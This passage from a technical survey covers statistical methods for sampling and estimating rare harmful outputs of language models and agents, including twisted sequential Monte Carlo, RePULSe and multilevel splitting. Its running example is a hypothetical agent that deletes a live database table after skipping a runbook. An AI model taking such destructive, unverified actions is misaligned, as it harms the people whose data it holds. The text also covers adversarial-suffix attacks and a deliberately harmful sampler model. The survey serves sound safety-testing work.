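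A difference between two harm posteriors is therefore evidence about an agent only if the environments behave alike. This matters most when someone samples harmful runs in a test environment and draws conclusions about deployment. Even if the agent is identical in both, the test will produce the wrong mix of accidents if its simulated backups fail for different reasons or at different rates than the real ones.

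### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's remedy is the fixed-environment calculation from the disk-space example. Its general form is a variational approximation, which means that one looks for the closest match to the target distribution within a restricted family. Here the family contains only the runs that some policy could produce in the real environment:

$$\max_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

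The environment's probabilities cancel in the KL term, as they did in the importance weights, so one can optimize this objective without knowing them. It is the same objective Korbak and colleagues analyzed, applied here to an agent. Training an agent with a KL penalty in a random environment therefore leads to the fixed-environment policy rather than the conditioned distribution. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) credits Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues with a different formulation, an entropy correction that penalizes plans that rely on lucky events.

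The fixed-environment version fails, however, when harm is defined strictly. Conditioning strictly on harm means giving harmful runs a reward of zero and harmless runs a reward of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. A text generator can, in theory, avoid the infinite penalty by putting all its probability on harmful texts, and its best policy is then the harm posterior. The disk-space agent can't avoid it, because even if it always deletes the table, the backup works 95% of the time and the run is harmless. Every possible policy has some chance of a harmless run, so all policies have an average reward of minus infinity and none is better than any other.

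One could use a large finite reward instead. After the agent skips the runbook, a reward of 100 raises the probability of deletion to 0.60, and a reward of 200 raises it to 0.996. But as the reward grows, the KL penalty matters less, and the calculation turns into a search for the policy most likely to cause harm. In the original example, every policy that always deletes the table is equally dangerous, so the penalty breaks the tie and 67% of runs still skip the runbook. In the version where reading the runbook protects the backup, the most dangerous policy is to skip it every time, so 100% of runs skip it and the 1% of accidents that happen after the agent reads it disappear.

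The fixed-environment version therefore differs from the harm posterior. It shows how an agent would act if it were pushed towards harm and had no control over luck. With a small reward its runs are mostly harmless, and with a large one they are no longer typical of the original agent.

### Conditioning on the attempt

A simpler remedy is to condition on what the agent did and ignore how it turned out. In the disk-space example, this would mean conditioning on the agent deleting the live table, whatever the state of the backup. The agent does this in 2,980 of ten million runs, and it skips the runbook in 67% of those. That share stays at 67% after the company adds the automatic repair, because the repair doesn't change the agent's behavior.

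Attempts also take fewer runs to sample. Rejection sampling needs about 3,400 runs to find one deletion, compared with 67,000 to find one deletion with a broken backup. A tester can get the same reduction by breaking the backup in every test run, so that all deletions count as harmful.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a precise condition for when this works. The paper studies return-conditioned policies, which learn from recorded runs to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward the run went on to earn. To use such a policy, one sets its reward input to a high value. The Decision Transformer is a popular example.

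Their simplest test offers three actions, and the recorded runs take each one equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. Of the recorded runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third gambled and won. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, while always taking the safe action would earn 1. More data doesn't help, because selecting the runs that earned 1 removes all the losing gambles.

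Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably achieve an outcome only if conditioning on the outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the disk-space example, conditioning on harm raises the chance of a broken backup from 5% to 100%, so harm does not meet this condition. Conditioning on deletion leaves the chance at 5%, because the backup is equally likely to be broken whether or not the agent deletes anything.

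ESPER is a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which events would pass. It trains one neural network to sort runs into groups and another to predict what the environment will do next. The sorting network is penalized whenever knowing a run's group improves the other network's predictions, so it learns to group runs by the agent's behavior rather than by luck. The policy then learns to aim for a group's average reward instead of the reward that a single run earned.

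The researchers tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games with random elements. On the gambling task it earned the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer's best result was −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, ESPER won 81% of the time and the Decision Transformer 57%. The method needs a reasonably good learned model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings. Applying the same idea to harm would mean grouping an agent's runs by what the agent did and labelling each group with its average rate of harm.

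Conditioning on the attempt removes only the luck that comes after it, so luck can still affect which runs contain an attempt. For example, if a confusing file listing makes the agent more likely to delete the live table, runs with confusing listings will be overrepresented among the deletions, even though the agent didn't choose the listing.

Conditioning on the attempt also ignores what the agent knows about the likely outcome. An agent that checks the backup, finds it sound and deletes a table is much less reckless than one that finds the backup broken and deletes the table anyway, but a test for deletion treats them alike. A better event would be a deletion where the agent had not confirmed that a working backup existed. Someone also has to decide what counts as an attempt, which may be harder than recognizing the damage when the harm is less clear-cut than deleting a table.

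An investigator can also record the agent's randomness separately from the world's. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, treats a randomized policy as a fixed rule that takes a stream of random numbers as an extra input. If the system logs those numbers along with everything the environment sends back, the investigator can tell which parts of a run came from the agent and which from the environment. If the investigator kept the agent's random numbers from a harmful disk-space run and randomly drew a new backup, harm would recur about one time in twenty. Rerunning an agent this way is also the basis for testing causes.

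Tolpin uses a related idea to compare policies. Each policy in a batch faces the same random draws from the environment, so differences in their scores come from the policies rather than from luck. However, the method infers a distribution over policies rather than over the runs of one existing agent, and the experiments use small problems such as grid worlds and Blackjack.

### Sampling successful runs from black-box agents

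Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, sampled from a distribution of this kind with real language-model agents, but conditioned on success instead of harm. Their target is $p(\text{run}) \, e^{r/\beta}$, the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived. They wanted to sample from it using black-box models, which outsiders can query but cannot inspect or train.

The method uses sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many copies of a process side by side and reallocates effort as they go:

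1. Collect ordinary runs of the agent, and train a smaller model on them to predict how much reward is still to come from any point.
2. On a new task, start 15 runs in parallel.
3. After a certain number of steps, pause and give each run a weight based on the smaller model's prediction.
4. Draw 15 runs at random from the current ones in proportion to the weights. Promising runs may appear several times and poor ones may vanish.
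5. Let all 15 continue. Some tasks have a second pause.

The calculation does not use the agent's own token probabilities. If the predictions were perfect, the weighted runs would approach the target distribution as the number of parallel runs increased.

The researchers tested the method in three simulated environments, with a limit of 10 or 20 steps per run. In WebShop the agent shops for a product that meets a description, in SciWorld it does school science experiments, and in TextCraft it crafts items from recipes. The table shows the average scores for two of OpenAI's 2025 models. In the last two columns, the score is from the best of the 15 runs.

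| Environment | Model | One run | Best of 15 ordinary runs | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

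Most of the improvement over a single run comes from having 15 tries, and resampling usually adds a little more. But resampling worsened GPT-5.1's results on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1's runs there were short and confident, which gave the smaller model too little variety to learn from, so it sometimes discarded runs that would have succeeded.

These scores don't measure whether the runs had the right proportions. A sampler that found one good solution and returned it every time would do well on the best of 15. The smaller model's training also gives reason to doubt the proportions. It learned from only the best of several attempts at each task, which would make it overestimate the reward of ordinary runs. It also learned to predict the average future reward, whereas the exact weights need the average of its exponential. The researchers accepted this bias to make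 training simpler, and it seems to do little damage when the goal is to pick good runs. In the disk-space example, though, it lowers the value of a deletion from 7.0 to 0.5.

The target itself also includes luck. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's probabilities in the policy and track only how the state changes, so their distribution favors runs in which random events in the environment happened to help. In a random environment, this distribution differs from the optimal policy that reinforcement learning would reach, although they describe the two as the same. For someone who just wants a good result from a simulation, a lucky run is as good as a skillful one. If the same sampler searched for harm, and an early message showed whether the backup worked, it would copy the runs in which the backup was already broken. Those are the right runs for the harm posterior, but their number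 is weak evidence of what the agent tends to do.

The rarity of harm would be a bigger obstacle. Hwang and colleagues work out a case in which success earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 1, so a run certain to succeed has only about 2.7 times the weight of one certain to fail. With harm as the reward, those settings would raise the disk-space agent's rate of harm from one run in 67,000 to one in 25,000. A smaller $\beta$ would raise it further, but the smaller model would still need examples of harm to learn from. For WebShop it learned from the best third of roughly 4,200 runs, many of which earned at least some reward. In 4,200 ordinary runs of the disk-space agent, there is a 94% chance that no harm occurs.

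## The chance of harm from each point in a run

Agentic Monte Carlo relies on a smaller model that predicts, partway through a run, how much reward is still to come. For sampling harmful runs, the useful prediction is the prefix harm probability, the chance that a run will end in harm given what has happened so far. Someone who knew this probability exactly at every point could sample from the harm posterior one step at a time, without discarding any runs. In practice, researchers train a neural network to approximate it. The main experiments use short texts from models with at most about a billion parameters.

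### How the chance changes from step to step

Let $h(\text{prefix})$ be the prefix harm probability (a function, unlike the history $h_t$). At the start of a run it equals the base rate. At the end it is 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if it isn't. At every point in between, it is the average of its possible values one step later:

$$h(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{\text{next}} p(\text{next} \mid \text{prefix}) \; h(\text{prefix} + \text{next})$$

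The next step may be an action by the agent or a reply from the environment. For the agent that frees disk space, one can work out the values from the end backward:

| Point in the run | $h$ | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| After a deletion, the check finds a broken backup | 1 | The run is harmful |
| The agent has deleted the live table | 0.05 | 0.05 × 1 |
| The agent has skipped the runbook | 0.0005 | 0.01 × 0.05 |
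| The agent has read the runbook | 0.000005 | 0.0001 × 0.05 |
| Start | 0.0000149 | 0.02 × 0.0005 + 0.98 × 0.000005 |

To sample a harmful run, multiply the ordinary probability of each possible next step by the factor by which that step changes $h$:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prefix}, S) = p(\text{next} \mid \text{prefix}) \; \frac{h(\text{prefix} + \text{next})}{h(\text{prefix})}$$

Skipping the runbook raises the chance of harm, $h$, from 0.0000149 to 0.0005, a factor of about 34, so conditioning on harm raises the probability of skipping from 0.02 to 0.67. Reading the runbook cuts $h$ to about a third, so the probability of reading falls from 0.98 to 0.33. On either route, the agent then deletes the table with probability 1 and the backup is broken with probability 1, because a run can't end in harm without both.

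The samples are exact because the factors cancel along the run. Every intermediate value of $h$ appears once on top of a fraction and once underneath. Only the last and first values remain, which leaves

$$p(\text{run}) \; \frac{h(\text{end})}{h(\text{start})} = \frac{p(\text{run})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]}{p(S)},$$

the harm posterior.

### Why the exact values are out of reach

The value of $h$ at the start is the base rate, so computing $h$ is at least as hard as computing the base rate. One can estimate $h$ at any point by letting the agent continue from there many times and counting the harmful endings. After a deletion, about one continuation in 20 is harmful, so this takes few continuations. After the agent has read the runbook, it takes 200,000 continuations on average to see one harmful ending. A real agent also has far too many possible prefixes to test each one.

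The sampler needs only the relative chances of harm, not the base rate. If skipping makes harm 100 times as likely as reading does, the odds of skipping to reading are 0.02 × 100 to 0.98 × 1, which again gives a 67% chance of skipping. A model could plausibly learn that careless runs are much more dangerous than careful ones without learning how dangerous either is.

Small errors in these relative values can still add up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the sampler has to produce strings without a *c*. It should pick *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the approximation of $h$ is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, and otherwise correct. The sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. On average, a string of 10,000 letters has about 238 too many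 *a*s, which is nearly five standard deviations, so the sampler's strings hardly overlap with the ones it should produce.

Rohatgi and colleagues let the sampler backtrack. At each step it can add a token or erase the last one, with probabilities that depend on the model and on approximate values for unfinished texts. If it runs long enough, it produces finished texts in the right proportions even when those values are imperfect. In tests on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for Python programs, it matched the correct distribution better than simpler samplers did.

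### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A more common way to cope with an imperfect approximation is sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind Agentic Monte Carlo. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, brought this method to language models with a learned approximation of $h$. They call the approximation a twist function, and $h$ itself, up to a constant factor, the optimal twist. With $\hat h$ for the approximation, the algorithm is:

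1. Start with $K$ copies of the prompt.
2. Add a token to each copy, drawn from a proposal $q$.
3. Give each copy the weight
$$w = \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})}{q(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})} \cdot \frac{\hat h(\text{prefix} + \text{token})}{\hat h(\text{prefix})},$$
where $\hat h$ is 1 for the bare prompt.
4. Resample the $K$ texts in proportion to their weights, as in Agentic Monte Carlo.
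5. Repeat until the texts are finished. At the last token, use the judge's verdict (1 or 0) in place of $\hat h(\text{prefix} + \text{token})$.

The method also estimates the base rate. At each step, take the average of the $K$ weights, then multiply these averages together.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, even if $\hat h$ is a poor approximation. The values of $\hat h$ cancel along a run just as the exact ones do, and at the last step the judge's verdict replaces the approximation. Copying doesn't change the expected total, because a text with twice the average weight gets two copies on average, and each copy counts at the average weight. The only condition is that $\hat h$ must not be zero for a prefix that could still lead to harm, because the algorithm would then discard that prefix permanently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026),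 in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, prove the same property for a related method that sorts partial texts into groups and copies them within each group.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one batch. If $\hat h$ had the same value everywhere, the algorithm would be equivalent to ordinary simulation. With 10,000 copies of the disk-space agent, about 86% of batches would then contain no harmful run and give an estimate of zero. The rest would give estimates of at least 100 in a million, while the true rate is 14.9 in a million.

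Sampling can go wrong even with perfect values of $h$ if the proposal is the agent's own policy. Of 10,000 copies, about 200 skip the runbook at the first step. Resampling increases these to about 6,700 and reduces the careful copies from 9,800 to about 3,300, which is the correct split. At the next step, about 67 of the careless copies delete the table. The careful copies delete it so rarely that in 72% of batches none of the 3,300 does.

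| | No careful copy deletes the table | One careful copy deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batches | 72% | 24% |
| Estimated base rate | 10 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Share of harmful runs that skip the runbook | 100% | 40% |

In the remaining 4% of batches, two or more careful copies delete the table. Averaged over all batches, the estimated base rate is correct, but the share that skips the runbook averages about 83% instead of 67%. This is because the share is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, and such ratios are biased in a finite sample. The 10,000 final runs would also be less varied than they look, since in most batches they all descend from about 67 deletions.

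Zhao and colleagues largely solve this with a better proposal, which draws each token with probability proportional to $p \times \hat h$. This is the exact sampling rule with the approximation $\hat h$ in place of $h$. In the disk-space example, every copy would then delete the table. The sampler needs a value of $\hat h$ for every token in the vocabulary, so the researchers designed the network to compute all of them at once.

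### Contrastive twist learning

A direct way to learn $\hat h$ is to generate ordinary texts, label how each one ended, and train the network to predict the label from a prefix. FUDGE, an earlier method, does this. Zhao and colleagues proposed contrastive twist learning, which instead compares two sets of prefixes.

Positive prefixes come from harmful texts, or at least approximately harmful ones. Negative prefixes come from the distribution that the current $\hat h$ implies, which is the model's own distribution over prefixes multiplied by $\hat h$. Training raises $\log \hat h$ on the positive set and lowers it on the negative set:

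$$\text{update} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\big[\nabla \log \hat h\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\nabla \log \hat h\big]$$

Training stops when the two sets have the same distribution, because the terms cancel. A single harmful text gives a positive prefix of every length.

This update minimizes the forward KL divergence at each prefix length. The researchers chose that direction because a method that ignores some kinds of harm early on would discard partial texts that could still lead to those harms.

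Training $\hat h$ can fail for lack of positive examples. If harm is common enough, rejection sampling supplies exact ones. Otherwise the method runs its own sampler with the current $\hat h$ and weights the finished texts by the judge's verdict. If none of those texts is harmful, all the weights are zero, and the method can't improve $\hat h$ until the sampler produces a harmful text.

Researchers often get around this with a graded score, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Even mildly offensive texts then give the network a signal to learn from. But the target is no longer the harm posterior, because it includes texts that a strict judge would call harmless.

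### Measuring the error from above and below

The same algorithm can measure how well it is sampling. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of $p(S)$ is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the average logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Repeating the algorithm and averaging the logarithms therefore gives a lower bound on $\log p(S)$.

To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues put one exact harmful sample among the $K$ texts and keep at least one copy of it through every resampling. This makes the estimates too high on average. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the harm posterior and the distribution of a single text that the algorithm returns. A small gap therefore guarantees that the sampler is nearly exact.

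With 10,000 copies of the disk-space agent and the agent's own policy as the proposal, the lower bound is about 0.12 below the true logarithm and the upper bound is about 0.14 above it. The bounds are therefore 0.26 apart, but the actual divergences add up to only about 0.13.

The guarantee applies to the average over many exact samples. A single exact sample has a 67% chance of coming from a run that skipped the runbook. Adding one more such run to thousands of others hardly changes the estimate, so the two bounds would appear to agree even though most batches contain no accidents from runs that followed the runbook. The check works best when there are many exact samples, but it is also least needed then.

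### The 2024 experiments

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters, tiny even for 2024. Every story began "Once upon a time, there was a", and a story counted as toxic if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of stories to produce a toxic one.

Simple importance sampling from the original model generally found no toxic stories. Resampling with the learned $\hat h$ brought the upper and lower bounds close together, but only with many parallel texts. Also using $\hat h$ in the proposal achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer texts, and with that proposal, resampling made no visible difference.

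They then compared training methods on two easier targets, both with graded scores. One was toxic stories again, weighted by the classifier's probability, and the other was one-star product reviews by GPT-2 Medium. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a sampler by minimizing the reverse divergence, while distributional policy gradient minimizes the forward divergence. The table shows how far each sampler was from the target, in natural-log units.

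| Method | Toxic stories, forward | Toxic stories, reverse | Reviews, forward | Reviews, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 3.24 | 0.77 | 1.01 |

A forward divergence of 1.07 means the sampler gave true toxic stories about a third of their correct probability, on geometric average. On the stories, contrastive twist learning had the lowest forward divergence and PPO the lowest reverse divergence, as their training objectives would suggest. Contrastive twist learning was only slightly ahead of distributional policy gradient. In a third task, filling in a gap in a text, exact samples took almost no compute to draw. Distributional policy gradient had a much lower forward divergence there, 4.90 compared with 8.87. In later comparisons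 by Xun and colleagues, contrastive twist learning did no better than plain fine-tuning on harmful samples.

The graded toxicity target was also not very rare or very toxic. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used the same model, opening line and classifier. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories, and those had an average toxicity score of only 0.378 out of 1. We can therefore learn little from the divergences in the table about events that happen once in 100,000 runs.

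### Learning in rounds

Kim and colleagues raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power, which made the target much more toxic. The average score rose to 0.913, and the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%, or about one story in 1,700. The original training method worked poorly with so few positive examples, especially because $\hat h$ was a small network, chosen to keep sampling fast.

They solved this by changing the model that generates the stories. They trained $\hat h$, ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and fine-tuned the story model on the results. The new model wrote toxic stories more often, so the next round of training had more positive examples. To keep the target the same, they multiplied each story's weight by its probability under the original model and divided by its probability under the new one.

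The average toxicity of the samples moved towards the target's with each round, even with few parallel texts. The proposal's forward divergence improved much less, from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. At 7.02, the proposal gives a true sample, on geometric average, roughly a thousandth of its correct probability. Resampling can correct some of this error, but these results show that a sampler can produce texts that are toxic enough while still being far from the right distribution.

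### RePULSe

Developers can also use a learned sampler of bad outputs to make a model safer. When reinforcement learning trains a model to avoid bad outputs, it directly lowers the probability of a particular output only if the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs, so training targets the remaining ones less and less often. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) introduced RePULSe, which trains a second model to find them.

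For a model $p_\theta$ and a reward $r$, the second model aims at the distribution

$$\sigma_\theta(x) \propto p_\theta(x)\, e^{-\beta r(x)},$$

which favors outputs that have a low reward but are still fairly likely. It is a softened harm posterior that uses a graded score, and it changes as $p_\theta$ learns. The main model then moves in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] \; - \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

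The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second term lowers the probability of the bad outputs, using importance weights to correct for the second model's errors. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, since higher values damaged the model's ordinary performance too much.

The second model is a full language model trained with a version of contrastive twist learning. In theory this version has the same average update as distributional policy gradient, but it avoided a failure that the researchers saw with that method. If all the samples for a prompt happened to be identical, distributional policy gradient made that text even more likely, and the sampler could get stuck on it. In contrastive twist learning, the positive and negative terms cancel when all the samples are the same.

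In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 tokens, mostly swear words. The outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

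Larger tests used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, replies of up to 20 and 100 tokens, and 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. A reply counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a strict threshold. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad replies, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad replies were rarest. All methods had the same sampling budget, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model as the others.

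The researchers also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. An attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 replies was bad. RePULSe seemed to make the models more resistant, but the test had only ten prompts.

Zhao, Li and colleagues note that the method's success probably depends on training the main model until it has almost stopped improving. In settings where training took longer to level off, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that trained for twice as many passes. They also expect bad outputs to be harder to find with a well-trained model, because the second model then has few examples to learn from. The second model is harmful by design, so a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

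RePULSe's second model is also a poor guide to typical bad outputs. When $\beta$ is 5, a reply with a reward of −7 gets about 148 times the weight of an equally likely reply with a reward of −6, so the worst outputs dominate. A strict threshold would have kept the original proportions among bad outputs, but it worked less well in limited tests because the second model gets no training signal when every sample is above the threshold. On harmless prompts, the second model tended to write nonsense, such as a list of heavy metals in reply to a question about the benefits of drinking water. Such samples are useful if the aim is to remove low-reward text, but they may have little to do with harm.

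### When some steps belong to the environment

An agent's run depends on both its tokens and its environment, and the sampler can't control the environment. In the disk-space example, exact sampling would require the backup to be broken in every run, but no choice of tokens can break a working backup.

The sampler can still tilt the agent's own actions. With exact values of $h$, the agent would skip the runbook in 67% of runs and delete the table in all of them. About one run in 20 would end in harm, compared with one in 67,000 under rejection sampling. No further correction is necessary here, because both kinds of accident depend on the same chance event. If reading the runbook also triggered the automatic repair, accidents after reading would need 50 times the weight of the others, because they would depend on a backup failure that is 50 times rarer. They would also be hard to find, because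 even after tilting, only one in 1,000 of the runs in which the agent reads the runbook would end in harm.

Resampling can also take account of the environment. After each reply, the sampler can weight a run by how much the reply changed $h$, then copy the runs where harm has become more likely. Copying an unfinished text only requires copying its tokens, but to copy an agent's unfinished run, the sampler must also duplicate the files, databases and running programs, because two copies that shared a database, for example, would interfere with each other. If the agent is talking to a real person, the sampler can't duplicate the conversation. Backtracking has the same problem, because erasing a command from the record doesn't undo what it did.

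A tester sometimes knows things the agent doesn't. Suppose the backup is already good or broken when the run begins, and the tester can check. If it is good, the chance of harm is zero from the start, so the tester can drop the run before the agent does anything. This would save 95% of the work without distorting the result. An approximation of $h$ that takes only the agent's history as input would not allow this, since it would give both kinds of run the same value.

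Agents also act through whole commands, and there are too many possible commands to score them all. The sampler could score each token within a command, but a partial command may reveal little about its consequences, and small errors can build up over the thousands of tokens in a long run. It could instead draw several complete commands from the agent and choose among them using $\hat h$. But the chance of a deletion after the agent reads the runbook is 0.0001, so the sampler would need about 10,000 candidates to include one deletion.

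A tester who can save and restore the environment can use replay to estimate $h$ at a chosen point without any training. Replay is practical only where harm is already fairly likely, so it can't replace a learned approximation at the beginning of a run.

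## Reaching rare harm in stages

A tester can work towards harm in stages instead of waiting for a rare harmful run. Suppose one run in ten comes somewhat close to harm, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on. Each stage takes a modest number of runs, however rare harm is overall. Physicists and structural engineers have used this idea for decades, and in 2026 several groups tried it on language models. Most of their experiments use short stories or single replies, one uses multi-turn conversations, and none uses an agent that acts on an environment.

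### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to harm. Let $E_k$ be the set of runs that score at least $L_k$, with thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m$, and suppose that only the harmful runs pass the last threshold. A run that passes one threshold also passes all the lower ones, so

$$p(S) = p(E_1) \; p(E_2 \mid E_1) \cdots p(E_m \mid E_{m-1}).$$

With five levels and a factor of 0.1 at each, harm has a probability of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. A population of 1,000 runs is enough to reach it:

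1. Run the agent 1,000 times, score the runs, and set a threshold that the top 100 pass.
2. Discard the other 900 and refill the population with copies of the survivors.
3. Vary the copies. Cut each one at a random step, restore the environment to that point, and let the agent continue. If the new run still passes the threshold, keep it. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Raise the threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 runs pass, and repeat from step 2 until the survivors are harmful.

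This takes 1,000 runs for the first level and 900 for each of the other four, or 4,600 in all. The same number of ordinary runs would have a 4.5% chance of producing any harm. If the runs at each level were independent, the estimated base rate would have a relative standard error of about 21%, and ordinary sampling would need 2.2 million runs to match that.

The survivors approximate the harm posterior because, on average, no step changes the relative proportions of the runs that remain. Discarding the runs below a threshold preserves these proportions, as does copying all the survivors equally. Varying the copies also preserves them, because the agent itself produces each new ending. Once the population has the right proportions, a move from one passing run to another of equal length happens as often as the reverse move. Runs of different lengths need a small correction, since a longer run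 has more places to cut. The calculation doesn't use the agent's token probabilities or the environment's.

However, the 100 harmful runs at the end are less varied than 100 independent ones because many share an ancestor. The 100 runs that pass the first threshold each start a family of about ten. Even if runs passed the later thresholds at random, only about 33 of those families would have members left at the end. In practice, runs resemble their ancestors, so a few high-scoring families can produce most of the final runs.

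The early steps vary the least. A cut near the start discards most of what made the run score well, so the new version usually fails the threshold and the old one stays. In the disk-space example, the agent decides early whether to read the runbook. A hundred harmful runs might therefore contain only a few independent instances of that decision, the one an investigator would most like to know about.

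### Transition path sampling

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by five physicists at the University of Nottingham, also cuts and regenerates texts, but replaces the thresholds with a gradual preference for high scores. The technique, called transition path sampling, comes from the study of how molecules move. For a text with score $\phi$ and a tilt of strength $b$, the target is

$$p_b(\text{text}) \propto p(\text{text}) \, e^{b\,\phi(\text{text})}.$$

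This is the softened distribution from control as inference, with a graded score as the reward. The sampler cuts the current text at a random point, and the model writes a new ending. The sampler always accepts the new text if its score is higher, and accepts it with probability $e^{-bd}$ if the score falls by $d$ (again for texts of equal length).

The conference slides for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* work through an example with a readability score, where higher means harder to read. The current text is "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86. The sampler cuts it after "blue", and the model continues it as "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, so the sampler accepts it. The next proposal changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The acceptance probability is 0.87 and the sampler's random draw is 0.94, so it rejects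 the change.

A strong tilt reaches rarer texts, but a chain that starts with one can take a long time to settle. The physicists therefore increased the tilt in ten steps, with 40,000 proposals at each. They discarded the first tenth of each stage and any stage where the parallel chains disagreed too much. Then they pooled the rest, along with some ordinary samples, and gave each text the importance weight

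$$w(\text{text}) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, e^{b_j \phi(\text{text})} / Z_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of samples from tilt $b_j$ and $Z_j$ is the constant that makes that tilted distribution sum to one. Nobody knows the constants in advance, but each is an average that the weighted samples can estimate, so a program adjusts them all until they are consistent. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the weight. The method can therefore work on a closed model, provided its interface can continue a partly written text.

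The test model has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. It wrote 100-token continuations of a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. The researchers scored each continuation with the automated readability index, which combines average word length and average sentence length, and counted text that was very difficult to read as the unwanted behavior. The chains used about 400 million tokens, as did the 4.2 million ordinary stories they generated for comparison.

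The ordinary stories were hardly more difficult than the training data, while those from the chains were far more difficult. According to the slides, the method estimated probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about a million samples, 100 million times fewer than ordinary sampling would need. That comparison doesn't measure accuracy, since nobody can check a probability of $10^{-14}$ by ordinary sampling. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. The researchers conclude that the estimates for these texts are probably of the right order of magnitude.

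The search for stories too advanced for children found gibberish. In one story, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" soon fills the text, repeating dozens of times. No person would write this, and nothing like it was in the training data, but the model gave such texts a high probability. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on simple patterns such as repetition when its text becomes unlike its training data. The readability index treats long words as difficult, so one enormous nonsense word makes a story look as difficult as academic prose.

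This discovery was still useful because counting repeated tokens takes little compute and works before a story is finished, so a developer could filter out such texts early. But the examples came from a strongly tilted chain, which favors the most extreme scores, so how common repetitive stories are there doesn't show what share of hard-to-read stories is repetitive when the model runs normally. Estimating that share would require applying the importance weights.

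### Weighted Ensemble sampling

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied a method from protein simulation that splits texts into copies while the model is still writing them. Unlike the twisted sequential Monte Carlo of Zhao and colleagues, it does not train an extra network. Each unfinished text has a weight, and the weights add up to one. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm sorts the texts into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies.

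For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 texts look ordinary and ten look dangerous. After the split, each group has 500 texts. Each ordinary text has a weight of 0.00198, and each dangerous one has a weight of 0.00002. The dangerous group gets 50 times as many chances to turn harmful as it had before the split, and its lower weights exactly offset the increase. At the end, the total weight of the harmful texts estimates the base rate.

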